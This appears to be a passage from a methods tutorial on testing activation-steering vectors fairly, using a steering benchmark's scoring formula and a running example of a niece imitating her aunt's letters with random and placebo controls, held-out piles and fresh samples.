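Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, include this control in their score. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can find the direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, such as Portuguese or tax-filing language. The agents choose from 131,072 directions, and the evaluator then steers the model with the chosen one. A judge model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the target appears in the steered output ($T_{\text{steered}}$), in the unsteered output ($T_{\text{base}}$), and in output steered with a random direction of equal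 length ($T_{\text{random}}$). The score is

$$100 \times \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_{\text{steered}} - \max(T_{\text{base}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

If the three ratings were 2.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the score would be 45. Subtracting only the unsteered rating would give 55. Tan and colleagues also choose the steering strength using five separate prompts, requiring only that the text doesn't degenerate.

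Their ceiling is partly circular, however. The agents compete against reference directions that human experts chose, and the texts that test how well a direction picks out its concept also helped validate most of the references. The references score 98.9 out of 100 on that test and the best agent 92.9, but some of the gap may come from how the references were selected. Tan and colleagues defend the references as fixed points of comparison, not tuned competitors. The steering scores, 57.8 for the references and 31.5 for the best agent, come from newly generated answers, so they are less affected.

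One random vector might be unusually good or bad by chance, so it is better to use several. If the aunt's vector is no better than random, it will beat all nineteen random vectors only one time in twenty.

Random vectors are an easy control to beat, though, because a random direction may barely affect the text at a strength where a real one transforms it. A placebo target is harder to beat. The niece builds a vector from a neighbour's letters, with the same recipe and the same number of letters, and measures whether it moves the output toward her aunt. Invented results might look like this:

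| Steering vector | Letters accepted as the aunt's |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Random, same length | 23% |
| Neighbour's garden letters | 46% |
| Aunt's letters | 55% |

Steering with the aunt's letters gained 35 points and steering with the neighbour's letters gained 26, so only 9 points are specific to the aunt. The other 26 could come from the garden, the decade, or anything else that makes a text sound less like a machine. If the neighbour happens to write like the aunt, 9 points is an underestimate, so the niece should try letters from several neighbours.

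As a placebo test, she can also mix her aunt's letters with the neighbours' letters, split them at random into "exemplars" and "contrast texts", and repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning and the classifier training. Neither set now has a style of its own, so any score above the floor comes from the procedure. This test would expose both shared texts and tuning on the reported score. It can't expose the garden problem if the neighbours also write about gardens, because both sets will still contain letters about gardens after the shuffle.

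### A protocol for the letters

The niece should divide the letters before she makes any choice that depends on them, including which layer to steer. She should also divide them by source and subject, because a random split would put letters to the same person in every pile, along with whatever those letters have in common.

Suppose some cousins find more letters. A reasonable division would be:

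| Pile | Letters | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Garden letters to the club, travel letters to her sister | Making the steering vector |
| Tuning | Letters to a school friend about books | Choosing the layer, the strength and the judge's prompt |
| Scoring | Letters to a nephew about his work | The main result and the ceiling |

This leaves fewer letters for building the vector. If she uses ten instead of twenty, the part of the vector that comes from the letters' peculiarities is about 1.4 times as large. A slightly noisier vector is still better than a score she can't interpret.

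If the club letters are all she has, she can rotate them. She builds on sixteen and scores on the other four, and does this five times so that each letter is used for scoring once. She has to redo the tuning in every round using only that round's sixteen, or the held-back letters will influence it. Even with rotation, all the letters come from the same source, so she should claim only that the steered letters resemble her aunt's letters to the club.

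The scorer should be designed differently from the steering method and trained on different texts. A same-author verifier trained on writing by thousands of strangers qualifies, as do readers who have seen only the scoring pile. She should first check that the scorer accepts genuine letters by her aunt and rejects letters by her neighbours. She should then use it to score the outputs from the random vectors and placebo targets, after tuning their strengths as carefully as the real vector's.

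After that she fixes the vector, layer, strength, prompts, scorer and number of outputs. Then she collects a second sample, with letters nobody looked at during the work, new requests and new outputs. This guards against influences that dividing the first sample can't remove, such as her memory of which letters scored badly. If the true hit rate is 50%, a new sample of 100 outputs will score 60% or more only about 3% of the time, while the best of fifty such settings will do so about 76% of the time. She should report the tuning score and the new score side by side so readers can see how much of the tuning score was luck.
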